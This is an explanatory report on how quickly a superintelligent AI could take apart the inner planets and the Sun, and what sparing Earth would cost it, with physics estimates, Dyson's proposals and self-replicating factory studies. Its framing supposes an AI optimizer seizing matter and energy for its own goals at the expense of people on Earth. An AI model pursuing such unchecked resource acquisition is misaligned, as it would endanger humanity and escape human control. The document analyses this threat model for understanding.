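# How Fast a Superintelligence Could Dismantle the Inner Solar System, and What Sparing Earth Would Cost It

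## The question and the physics behind it

Planetary disassembly means lifting a planet's material out of its gravity, piece by piece, and turning it into something else, such as solar collectors, computers or spacecraft. Nobody has machinery that could do this, but physicists and engineers have been estimating since 1960 what it would take, at first to work out what an alien civilization's projects might look like through a telescope. The estimates are now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because a superintelligence (an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task) might develop the machinery much sooner than people would, and might want to use it.

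How soon could a superintelligence dismantle the planets and the Sun, and would it lose much by sparing Earth? If the work takes millions of years, it may not reach Earth for a very long time. But if a superintelligence could dismantle the inner planets within decades, people alive today might see it happen, and their survival would depend on what it wanted and how much it would lose by leaving Earth intact.

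In this report, an optimizer is an agent, usually a superintelligent AI, that directs matter and energy to its own goals and gains from having more of both. Many goals would give an agent a use for more. An agent that wants to prove theorems can use more computers, and one that wants as many happy people as possible can use more places for them to live. Writers on AI safety use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with quite different final aims end up wanting the same means. This is an assumption about motives, so calculations of gravity or sunlight can't support it. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set motives aside for most of their analysis, assuming that humanity badly wants to colonize the universe and asking whether it could.

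Motives make a large difference to the outcome. Sandberg's *What kinds of grand futures are there?* points out that a civilization content with modest lives would not reach very far, and that one devoted to tending Earth's biosphere might build on an enormous scale to protect it without settling space. A civilization that wanted to maximize happiness might race to convert as much matter as it could. The paper also mentions a possible trade in which expansionists leave Earth to the people who would rather stay.

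### Sunlight and gravity

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. This total, called the solar luminosity, is a convenient unit for projects of this size. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of it. Nearly all the rest passes the planets and escapes into interstellar space, and capturing it would require collectors all the way around the Sun. The usual design is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors, each on its own orbit.

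Against this supply stands the energy that holds a planet together. Its gravitational binding energy is the least energy that would pull it apart and carry all its matter away against its own gravity. For a sphere of uniform density,

U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in metric units), M the mass and R the radius. To derive the formula, imagine peeling the planet in thin layers, outermost first. When the remaining ball has radius r and mass m, carrying off a layer of mass dm costs Gm·dm/r. In a uniform ball m equals M(r/R)³, so a layer of thickness dr costs 3GM²r⁴/R⁶ times dr, and the sum of all the layers from the centre to the surface is 3GM²/5R. For Mercury, with a mass of 3.30 × 10²³ kg and a radius of 2.44 × 10⁶ m,

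U = 3 × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (3.30 × 10²³)² / (5 × 2.44 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules.

The Sun puts out that much energy in a little under 80 minutes.

Escape speed, √(2GM/R), is the speed at which an object leaves a body for good without any further push. It is 4.3 km/s for Mercury, 11.2 km/s for Earth and 618 km/s for the Sun. A kilogram moving at Mercury's escape speed carries about 9 megajoules (million joules), or 2.5 kilowatt-hours, and a kilogram moving at Earth's carries about 63 megajoules. Taking apart a whole planet requires, on average, three-fifths as much energy per kilogram, because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. That average is 5.4 megajoules per kilogram for Mercury and 37.5 for Earth.

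The table applies the uniform-sphere formula to seven bodies. Most of the masses and radii are NASA values archived in Aye's *Planetary Fact Sheets* (2025). The Moon's mass and radius come from the British Astronomical Association's *Sun, Moon and Planets*.

| Body | Mass (kg) | Binding energy (joules) | Time of full solar output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5.5 minutes |
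| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 78 minutes |
| Mars | 6.42 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 3.6 hours |
| Venus | 4.87 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10³² | 4.8 days |
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10³² | 6.8 days |
| Jupiter | 1.90 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 170 years |
| Sun | 1.99 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁴¹ if uniform, 6.9 × 10⁴¹ with its dense core | 19 to 57 million years |

The energy needed rises steeply with a planet's size because, at a given density, binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius. Earth is 2.6 times as wide as Mercury and takes about 125 times the energy. Even so, dismantling all four inner planets and the Moon would take only twelve days of the Sun's total output. Earth accounts for more than half of that energy and half the mass of the inner planets, so an optimizer that spared it would give up much of the rock close to the Sun. But Earth is a much smaller part of everything within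 reach, with about 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets and three millionths of the mass of the Sun.

Real bodies are denser toward the centre, so they are more tightly bound than the formula implies. Correcting for this raises Earth's figure from 6.8 days to about 7.5 and triples the Sun's. The higher solar value comes from Sandberg, who used it to calculate the power of a star-swallowing weapon in a *Star Wars* film.

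The table also leaves out the energy machines need to melt rock, separate its elements and make something from them. Sandberg allows 2.65 megajoules per kilogram for heating and melting silicon. That is small next to the 37.5 megajoules it takes to lift an average kilogram of Earth, but more than the 1.7 megajoules it takes to lift an average kilogram of the Moon.

### Waste heat

Energy that goes into lifting leaves with the cargo. Most of the rest ends as heat: friction in the motors, resistance in the cables, the light that a collector fails to convert. On an airless planet no wind or water carries this heat off, and most of it has to leave as radiation. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate for an ideal radiating surface:

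power per unit of area = σT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Earth radiates about 236 watts per square metre, roughly as an ideal surface at 254 K would. Because of the fourth power, a surface at twice the temperature radiates sixteen times as much heat.

Under this law, a small planet overheats very quickly. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman, calculates that if the Sun's whole output arrived at Mercury and turned to heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate energy as fast as it received it. It would become plasma long before then. Heat is mainly a problem at the planet being dismantled, because a swarm of collectors spread around the Sun at Mercury's distance would have more than 500 million times Mercury's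 area. The swarm could handle the same power at around 630 K, even if only the collectors' outward faces radiated.

### Growth by doubling

An optimizer would begin with a small self-replicating plant rather than a Dyson swarm. Such machinery grows exponentially for as long as it has material and power. The doubling time is how long the industrial base takes to double in size. Ten doublings multiply the base by about a thousand, and seventy by about 10²¹.

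Sandberg gives a simple model of how this works for solar collectors. Let A be the collecting area at some moment, k the usable power from each square metre and x the energy it takes to make and lift one more square metre. If all the power goes into making collectors, the area grows at the rate

dA/dt = (k/x)A

and so A increases by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every interval of x/k. Sandberg takes k as 300 watts and x as 40 megajoules, for collectors that weigh a kilogram per square metre and consist of material lifted from Earth. The interval is then 37 hours, and the doubling time about 26 hours. Starting from a few hundred square metres, the plant needs about seventy doublings to surround the Sun at Earth's distance, and it finishes in 78 days. The finished swarm would weigh a little less than Mercury.

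Under these assumptions, the size of the first plant hardly matters. A plant a million times larger would save twenty doublings, or about three weeks. Nearly all of the planet's material also moves near the end. Eleven days before completion, the swarm has a thousandth of its final area, and the planet is still almost intact.

The doubling time matters a great deal more. If the base doubled once a year, the same seventy doublings would take seventy years. At growth of 2 percent a year, which Sandberg treats as normal for human economies, they would take about 2,400. (His own estimate for that case is 250 years, which looks too short by a factor of ten on his own formula.)

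### What can limit the speed

Four things can slow the work: the total energy it needs, the power the optimizer can collect, the time machines take to build more machines, and the difficulty of getting rid of heat.

Total energy sets the times in the table. Sandberg calls them strict lower bounds, but they apply only to a project powered solely by sunlight. An optimizer that also fused hydrogen on a large scale could in principle go faster. In practice, dismantling a planet takes more energy than is needed to overcome its gravity. Sandberg reports a figure of 22 days for Earth, about three times the gravitational minimum, from Robert Bradbury, whose unpublished analysis of planetary disassembly inspired the Mercury scheme in Armstrong and Sandberg. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, a message to an online discussion list, Bradbury (1999) explained that he assumed the machines would have to break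 every atomic bond in the planet, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

Collecting the power is a much tighter constraint at the start. Perfect solar panels covering the whole sunlit face of Mercury would catch about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and lifting the planet with that power would take some 330,000 years. The same job would take 78 minutes with the Sun's full output. To get from the first figure to the second, the optimizer has to put collectors into space early and use their power to launch more.

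How quickly it can do so depends on the machines. Sandberg draws on a survey by Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas of organisms and machines that copy themselves, in which the time to make a copy rises roughly with the fourth root of the copier's mass. A replicator the size of a bacterium needs about half an hour, and a hundred-tonne one needs 5.6 years. Across this range, building a very light swarm would take from 32 hours to 378 years, though Sandberg rules out the fast end because there would not be enough power in time to lift so much matter. Moving material the distance between Earth and the Sun also takes about a year, however fast the factories run. Sandberg says slow transport is the main reason he and Armstrong estimated that dismantling Mercury would take decades (31 years in their paper), while the simple model gives months.

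Heat becomes a serious problem late in the work, when a noticeable share of the Sun's output is going to one small planet. Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K, and tantalum hafnium carbide, the most heat-resistant material thequantummilkman considers, melts at around 4,000 K. At 2,000 K, Mercury's whole surface radiates about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, less than a five-millionth of the Sun's output. If each joule used for lifting produces a joule of waste heat, the 78 minutes in the table becomes more than 800 years at 2,000 K and about fifty years at 4,000 K.

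Another member of the list had already pressed Bradbury on this objection in 1999. He admitted that he had glossed over the problem and suggested sending the heat into the planet, into the departing material and out through radiators. By rough estimates, the planet is a poor place to store heat, since at full solar power Mercury would warm by about two degrees a second and the ground would begin to melt within a quarter of an hour. Departing rock would work better, but a kilogram that leaves 2,000 degrees hotter carries away only about one megajoule of heat, while lifting it takes more than five on average. The rock could therefore carry off all the waste heat only if the machines lost less than a fifth as much energy as they put into lifting.

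The remaining option is to shed the heat through radiators. Bradbury pictured panels on diamond-like stalks that grow up from the ground, with coolant circulating through them and the radiating surface expanding as the heat load increases. Shedding one percent of the Sun's output at 1,000 K would take a radiating area about 900,000 times the surface of Mercury. Physics allows this, but the radiators take material and time to build, so the heat limit partly turns back into a question of how fast machines can build. Bradbury also thought melting the planet would help, since molten rock is easier to separate and pump than solid rock. That may be right, but his launchers and power receivers would still have to stay solid.

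### Exploratory engineering

Calculations of this kind are part of what the engineer K. Eric Drexler named exploratory engineering. He describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. Armstrong and Sandberg define it as working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly be achieved by future engineers. They add that compatibility with physics is much easier to establish than plausibility for future engineers.

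Armstrong and Sandberg make two assumptions to bridge the gap. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. Bacteria and acorns copy themselves, so self-copying machines should be possible. The second is that people can automate any task they can perform, so the size of a job stops being a barrier once there is energy and equipment to build more equipment. Both assumptions seem reasonable over the few millennia they have in mind, but neither includes a date by which people will have these abilities.

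The method has had successes. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, recalls that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they were in use. Epoch AI concedes that it chose these examples because they worked and that a full list of attempts might look much worse. It also says that a good result identifies a plausible route to a technology, given enough resources, but does not predict when anyone will take it.

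These estimates count time from when the first working machinery is in place. They omit the time a superintelligence would need to invent, test and deliver that machinery, which is a serious gap. Epoch AI proposes estimating this development time directly, by fixing how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control, and then asking how long they would need to develop a particular technology. It finds that almost nobody has tried this.

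Critics of exploratory engineering object that a design can be self-consistent and obey the laws of physics, yet be no evidence that anyone can build it, if no one can describe the steps from existing tools. Its defenders reply that there are usually many possible designs and only one has to work. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on that reply when they call their scheme robust because most of its parts have substitutes. The objection matters little for the times in the table, which don't depend on any design. It matters more for estimates of how long a particular scheme would take, because such an estimate can be consistent with every physical law it includes and still be wrong because it omits another. Mercury's overheating is an example. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the planet's core, but their 31-year estimate includes no limit on how much heat the surface can radiate.

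## Dyson's proposals for taking planets apart, 1960 and 1966

The first published calculation about dismantling a planet was part of a proposal for finding aliens. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested listening for radio signals from other civilizations. Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, wondered how astronomers could detect aliens who didn't want to communicate. In a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *Detecting aliens through artificial sources of infra-red*, he explained that any large industry has to get rid of waste heat, which a telescope might pick up.

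Dyson proposed looking for alien civilizations by their infrared radiation in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a one-page paper published in *Science* in June 1960. The method has been disappointing. Infrared surveys later found millions of such sources, mostly young stars surrounded by warm dust, and at 93 Dyson told the journal Glass Bead that infrared was not a good way to look. But to show that there might be something to find, he had to argue that a civilization could use nearly all the light of its star. That argument is still the starting point for work on planetary disassembly.

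### The argument of 1960

Because industry develops very quickly compared with stars, Dyson inferred that any civilization astronomers happened to observe would probably be millions of years old, and would have grown until it ran short of matter or energy. He took the solar system as his model. In 1960 people drew on the biosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁶ kg of material, and used about 10¹³ watts. He thought they might at most reach the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10²⁷ kg, and the whole output of the Sun, which is 40 billion times as much matter and 40 trillion times as much power.

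To show that this was not absurd, Dyson first noted that population and industry growing at 1 percent a year would increase a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, or forty doublings of seventy years each. He then put the energy needed to "disassemble and rearrange" a planet of Jupiter's size at about 10⁴⁴ ergs (10³⁷ joules), which the Sun radiates in 800 years. Finally, he calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, would form a layer of two tonnes per square metre. The layer would be 2 to 3 metres thick, enough to contain a habitable environment and the machinery to run it.

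A closed shell at that distance would settle at about 278 K (5 °C). Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* and Narasimha, Safonova and Sivaram (2023), in *Making Habitable Worlds*, both put Dyson's shell at Earth's distance, where it would reach about 120 °C. Many readers also pictured a solid shell. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, recounts that Dyson replied within months that a solid shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a swarm of separate objects.

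Narasimha and colleagues object to the assumption that populations grow until resources run out, since technology and social norms can change the trend. Dyson conceded that the assumption was "anthropomorphic". The objection is a good one against a forecast about people or aliens, but it is weaker against an optimizer, whose reasons to expand don't depend on population growth.

Industrial growth takes up most of Dyson's schedule. An industry that starts at 10¹³ watts and grows by 1 percent a year needs about 3,100 years to reach the Sun's full output, and by then it has used a total of about a century's worth of that output. If the industry doubled every year instead, it would get there in about 45 years, and supplying the energy to dismantle Jupiter would take longer than the growth. Dismantling Earth takes only about a week of the Sun's output, so growth would still account for nearly all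 the time.

### Where the 800 years come from

Dyson does not show how he calculated his figure of 800 years. It is almost five times the minimum of 170 years given by the uniform-sphere formula for Jupiter's binding energy. A simple model of a compressible ball of gas, which allows for the planet's denser centre, raises that minimum to about 215 years.

"Rearranging" the material adds little to the total. The shell would be closer to the Sun than Jupiter is, so matter moving there loses orbital energy, about 2.6 × 10³⁵ joules in all. Even if the builders had to use that much energy for braking, it would add only 22 years. Processing would add even less, since melting a kilogram takes a tiny fraction of the 1,100 megajoules needed to lift an average kilogram of Jupiter. The rest of the gap is probably rounding, or an allowance for inefficient machines. Machines that wasted about two and a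 half joules for each joule of useful work would bring the total to roughly 800 years.

All these times assume that the builders already control the Sun's whole output. With only the sunlight that falls on Jupiter, about 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, they would need some 85 billion years. Richard Carrigan describes this as a bootstrap problem in *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008). One way around it is to fuse Jupiter's hydrogen. Narasimha and colleagues estimate that this would release about 10⁴² joules, a hundred thousand times Dyson's estimate of the energy needed to dismantle the planet.

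### Jupiter as a source of material

Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are little use for building. Narasimha and colleagues say about 13 percent of its mass is usable, while Sandberg estimates about 3 percent in *Dyson Sphere FAQ*. The higher figure is hard to accept because it implies that Jupiter alone has more usable material than they find in all the rock in the solar system, including the cores of the giant planets. At Dyson's distance, 13 percent of Jupiter's mass would provide about 220 kg per square metre and 3 percent about 50 kg, while Dyson assumed 2,000 kg.

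So Jupiter can't supply a shell metres thick unless someone turns its hydrogen into heavier elements. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) describes a proposal of this kind by J. H. Fremlin and Anthony Michaelis, in which craft would scoop up Jupiter's atmosphere, fuse the hydrogen and use the energy to carry the products away. Sandberg replies that anyone who can fuse elements on that scale has little reason to build a Dyson sphere.

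A swarm that only collects power needs far less material. Sandberg estimates that the inner planets, the Moon and the asteroids together would provide 42 kg for every square metre of a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, and thin collectors might need only about 1 kg per square metre. The inner planets are also much easier to take apart than Jupiter. An optimizer that needed power quickly would therefore have good reason to dismantle them first, which would be worse for anyone living on Earth than starting with Jupiter.

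### Spinning a planet apart

Dyson took up the engineering in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology*, a chapter in a 1966 volume honouring the physicist Hans Bethe. The editors had apparently asked for "informal and provocative" articles, according to Merzbacher's review of the book, *A Festschrift for Hans A. Bethe*. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (Voros, 2014) lists the rules Dyson set himself: look for the largest artificial activities that the laws of physics allow, assume only technology that people in 1965 could understand, and ignore the cost. Dyson was interested in the most conspicuous civilization in a million, because astronomers would be most likely to see it.

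Dyson did not recommend any of this. He wrote in the 1960 paper, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system", and in another part of the 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he said of taking planets apart that he "wasn't advocating that". Lunan (2023) attributes to him a nightmare in which intelligence becomes "a purposeless technological cancer" and destroys one planetary system after another. Dyson was also cautious about evidence, and Wright quotes him as saying that nobody should call an object artificial unless it looked abnormal in at least two independent kinds of observation.

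His method was to use the planet as the moving part of an electric motor. In the interview he describes attaching a homopolar generator to it and spinning it faster and faster "until the equator flies away and it becomes a disc". The simplest homopolar generator is a metal disc in a magnetic field parallel to its axle. Turning the disc drives a current between the axle and the rim. Conversely, feeding in a current turns the disc, because the magnetic field pushes sideways on a current that crosses it.

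In the planetary version that Freitas describes, engineers lay conducting windings around the planet along its lines of latitude. Currents on the order of microamperes per square centimetre then give the planet a magnetic field. Generators in orbit produce an opposing field and follow paths on which they exert a torque (a turning force) on the planet. Each generator transfers some of its orbital momentum to the planet's spin, so a continuous stream of them is needed.

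His description seems to leave out part of the circuit. Magnetic force acts at right angles to a current, so a current running exactly east to west can't push the ground east. Some current must also flow north to south, or between the surface and the interior, as it flows from axle to rim in the disc. The "metallic grids" in Armagh Planetarium's account of the 1966 paper would provide a path for that current.

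### Earth as an example

Material at the equator comes loose when the planet turns so fast that gravity can no longer hold it in its circle. For a rigid sphere with rotation rate ω, this happens when

ω²R = GM/R²

and the rotation period is then

T = 2π√(R³/GM)

For Earth, T is about 5,060 seconds, or 84 minutes, the same as the period of a satellite orbiting just above the surface. The planet would spin seventeen times as fast as it does now, and the ground at the equator would move at 7.9 km/s.

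Rotational energy is ½Iω², where I, the moment of inertia, measures how hard a body is to spin. Earth's is about 0.33MR², or 8.0 × 10³⁷ kg m². Reaching the 84-minute period would take about 6.2 × 10³¹ joules, which is 45 hours of the Sun's output and a little over a quarter of Earth's binding energy.

A real planet would bulge as it sped up. Gravity is weaker at the edge of the bulge, so material there comes loose at a slower spin, which may be why Dyson gives a period of about 100 minutes. Freitas puts the energy needed to reach that spin at 4 × 10³⁰ joules, but the formula gives about ten times as much. The true period could be longer still, because over long times a body as large as Earth behaves much like a liquid, and a uniform liquid ball of Earth's density can't turn faster than about once in 145 minutes. Beyond that limit, extra torque flattens it instead of making it spin faster.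 Earth's dense core makes it easier for material to leave the equator, so the real planet's period lies somewhere between these cases, and finding it would take a detailed model.

Dyson's method is attractive because it avoids launching the planet piece by piece. Earth would make 6 × 10¹⁸ loads of a thousand tonnes each, and clearing them in a thousand years would take about 190 million launches a second. Mass drivers, which launch material in separate loads, are central to the later scheme for Mercury. In Dyson's scheme, the torque acts on the whole planet at once, and the outermost layer floats off when it reaches orbital speed. In a passage Freitas quotes, Dyson says disassembly then "will proceed steadily" as the angular momentum rises.

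But spinning doesn't reduce the total energy needed. Material that comes loose at 7.9 km/s is in a very low orbit, with half the energy it needs to escape. The remaining energy has to come from more torque, or from machines that collect the debris and move it.

### How fast the motor could run

According to Armagh Planetarium, a planet like Jupiter would take tens of thousands of years to begin flying apart. It is unclear how the grid would work on Jupiter, which has no solid surface to hold it. Spinning Earth up over 30,000 years would take an average of 6.5 × 10¹⁹ watts, which is nearly 400 times the sunlight that reaches Earth but less than a five-millionth of what the Sun emits.

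A stronger magnetic field could spin up Earth in much less than tens of thousands of years. Magnetic fields can exert a sideways pull on each square metre of roughly B²/μ₀, where B is the field strength and μ₀ is a constant, 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ in metric units. By this estimate, a 30,000-year spin-up needs a field of about 7 millitesla, more than a hundred times Earth's natural field. Because the pull grows with the square of the field, a ten-year spin-up would need only about 0.4 tesla, which is modest for a laboratory magnet. The pull on the ground would be slightly more than atmospheric pressure, and the power would be about 2 × 10²³ watts, or one part in 2,000 of the Sun's output.

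Heat is a tighter limit. A ten-year spin-up would put about 390 megawatts into every square metre of Earth's surface, but ground at 2,000 K, close to the melting point of rock, can radiate only 0.9 megawatts per square metre. Less than a quarter of one percent of the power could therefore be lost as heat at the surface. Copper windings ten centimetres thick could meet that limit, losing at most a few hundredths of a percent to resistance.

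The effect on the interior is harder to assess. The grid pulls on the crust, which has to drag along the mantle and a core of partly liquid iron. The equator would move outward by roughly a thousand kilometres or more, breaking and grinding rock. Neither Freitas nor Armagh Planetarium estimates how much heat this would produce. The heat might be manageable over 30,000 years, but over ten years it could melt the planet and destroy the grid.

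Turning the planet forward also slows the generators in their orbits, so they would fall without a fresh supply of momentum. Earth's motion around the Sun has more than 200,000 times the angular momentum the spin-up requires, but Dyson's builders would need machinery to transfer it. Freitas mentions an alternative, fusion rockets fired sideways along the equator, which would get their momentum by throwing exhaust into space. To use solar power, the builders would first have to put up collectors with hundreds to a million times the area of Earth's sunlit face, and get the material for them from somewhere else.

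## Self-replicating factories and how fast industry could double

The practical way to get equipment on the scale of Dyson's projects is to have machines build more machines, and the timetable depends mostly on how quickly they can multiply.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. Many people thought this was impossible, and *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes some of their arguments. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Another was that the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

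Von Neumann avoided the endless descriptions by having the machine use its instructions twice. He imagined it moving about in a "sea" of spare parts with a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape lists it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second body. Then it copies the tape onto the new machine's blank one, without carrying out the instructions, and switches the new machine on. The tape only has to describe a machine with a blank tape, so it doesn't have to describe itself. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they read to build proteins and copy when they divide.

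For a rigorous proof, von Neumann replaced the machine with a pattern on an endless chequerboard, an idea he got from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern could do anything a general-purpose computer can and also build other patterns, including a copy of itself. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the simplest example as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 squares of instructions.

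Self-copying machines are logically possible. But von Neumann's first machine copies itself from ready-made parts, while a real factory has to make its parts out of rock.

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980 a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara sketched a self-replicating factory for the Moon. It would start as a 100-tonne "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to pave a disc 120 metres across, set up the factory there under a roof of solar cells, and strip-mine a ring of ground around it. Inside, machines would extract elements from the soil with acid, cast and cut them into parts, and assemble the parts. After a year of unpacking, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components each year.

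Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimate that the factory would use about 1.7 megawatts of power, within a range of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. A full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone today.

The team assumed a replication time of one year, estimated what each part of the factory would need to meet that schedule, and found the total consistent with a seed of 100 tonnes. The energy supply might have allowed a faster pace. Running at 1.7 megawatts for a year provides about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of new factory, while *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) gives 80 megajoules per kilogram for crude aluminium smelting. If building the whole factory took 80 megajoules per kilogram, the seed would have enough power to copy itself in under two months.

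A factory that makes its own mass in a year can double in less than a year if each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready. In the ideal case, the factory grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every year and doubles every 8.3 months. Freitas and Zachary calculate that the factory would make about a million tonnes a year after ten years and 4 billion tonnes a year after eighteen, roughly as much as all human industry at the time.

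### Closure

A factory's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had reached 90 to 96 percent, with Earth supplying the rest as "vitamin parts" that are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. NASA's team aimed for 100 percent of materials and parts, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Its seed even included a seven-tonne plant for making chips.

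Freitas and Zachary give a simple test of whether full closure is possible. Suppose the factory has N parts, and making each one calls for an average of λ new parts that aren't yet on the list. Those parts call for others, and the full list comes to

N(1 + λ + λ² + …) = N/(1 − λ)

if λ is less than 1. At λ = 0.5 the list doubles, at λ = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long, and at λ = 1 or more it never ends. The world economy passes the test, since it makes all its own machines, though with billions of people helping. How small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be is unknown, and the NASA study didn't settle it.

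Rare elements make the last few percent expensive. The amount of soil that a factory must process to get enough of one element, per kilogram of product, is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the process recovers. The scarcest element sets the total. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as US industry would have to process 2,984 kg of lunar soil for each kilogram it built. NASA's design used only 18 elements, chosen to suit the Moon, and needed 45 kg. Both could get more than 90 percent of their material from 14 kg of soil or less.

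Importing the last few percent of a factory's parts makes sense for the first few copies, but not for taking apart a planet. If a factory with 95 percent closure grew to the mass of Mercury, the imported parts would weigh more than a fifth as much as the Moon. An optimizer would need almost complete closure long before its factory grew that large.

### Why Freitas's probe was so slow

Freitas had already designed a much slower replicator for a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that carries self-replicating machinery and builds more probes where it lands. The probe would put about 500 tonnes of equipment, including a 443-tonne seed, on a small moon of a giant planet orbiting another star. Over 500 years the seed would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would then spend another 500 years building a new probe of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. The first copy would therefore take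 1,000 years, and the factory could then build another every 500 years.

A factory that grows from 443 to 346,000 tonnes in 500 years doubles every 52 years. Its growth is this slow mainly because it needs so much ore. Freitas assumed refineries could process their own mass of ore in about four hours, but each kilogram of new factory required about 27,000 kg of ore because he based the seed's composition on everything US industry consumes, including elements that are very rare in asteroid-like rock. At that rate, a refinery needs 13 years to produce its own mass. Refineries make up only 17 percent of the factory, so the whole factory would need about 75 years to produce its own mass if it stayed the same size. Because the added capacity also produces, the factory doubles in 52 years.

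The finished probe requires even more ore, 108,000 kg per kilogram of probe, not counting fuel. Two-thirds of that ore is needed for molybdenum. Collecting the helium-3 fuel takes about 21 balloon factories in the giant planet's atmosphere at a time. Replacing them as they wear out brings the total to 560 balloons, equal to 29 percent of the factory's mass.

Chips were also a problem because, by Freitas's figures, a chip-making robot needs 32 years to produce its own mass, while a robot that makes ordinary parts needs about a week. Including enough chip-making equipment from the start would have nearly tripled the weight of the seed, so some of the robots set aside for chip-making would instead spend 267 years copying themselves before they made any chips.

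Most of this delay comes from the choice of materials. If Freitas's refineries needed only 45 kg of ore for each kilogram they produced, as in NASA's design, they could produce their own mass in eight days. Ore would then no longer limit how fast the factory could replicate, though the supply of chips probably would.

### What living things show

Living things copy themselves far faster than either of these designs. Bacteria that double in half an hour usually live in a broth that already contains sugars and amino acids, which is close to von Neumann's sea of parts. Algae are better evidence, because they build themselves from water, carbon dioxide, dissolved minerals and sunlight. The fastest double every couple of hours (Binder 2026, *The AI Industrial Explosion*), so physics allows very fast copying from simple raw materials.

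Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, doubts that anything like algae could run an economy. Algae can't generate electricity, support large rigid structures or send energy over long distances. A mining economy also has to crush rock, separate metals from oxygen, and haul material between specialized factories.

A factory that doubled in half an hour would also need far more power than solar panels of the same weight could supply. If a kilogram of factory takes 40 megajoules to make, about the same as a kilogram of the very thin solar panels that Binder designs, the factory would need 15 kilowatts per kilogram. A kilogram of those panels delivers about 0.4 kilowatts on Earth. Algae need less power because most of their weight is water, which they take in ready-made.

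### How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth in which robots build more robots and factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that a fully automated industrial base could at first double in about a year. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three stages: AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for doubling times of about a week.

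The speed-up comes from learning to make robots more cheaply and quickly. Drawing on past progress in sectors such as chips and farming, Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If that pattern held from yearly to weekly doubling, the change would take between 1.4 and 7 years. But in the slow, seven-year case, the number of robots would have to grow nearly 400-million-fold. If there were ten million robots at the start and each used a kilowatt, the final population would need more than twenty times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so most of that growth would have to happen in space.

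Binder's estimate depends less on extrapolation. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each industry buys from every other and what equipment it owns. He assumes that robots and AI replace all the workers but that production methods stay the same. A version with a single industry shows how the method works. Suppose a dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of inputs and requires b dollars of equipment, of which a fraction d wears out each year. Growth at rate g takes another gb dollars of equipment, so if all output goes back into production,

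1 = a + db + gb, and therefore g = (1 − a)/b − d

With illustrative values of a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and d = 0.1, g is 0.61 per year and the economy doubles in 1.1 years. Binder does the same calculation with 398 industries to find the mix that can grow fastest together. Von Neumann invented this calculation as well.

The table shows how Binder's doubling time lengthens as he adds costs and delays.

| What the estimate includes | Plants staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | Every machine running all the time |
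|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 9.8 months | 6 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 10.5 months | 6.6 months |
| Also higher mining and fuel costs | 12 months | 6.9 months |
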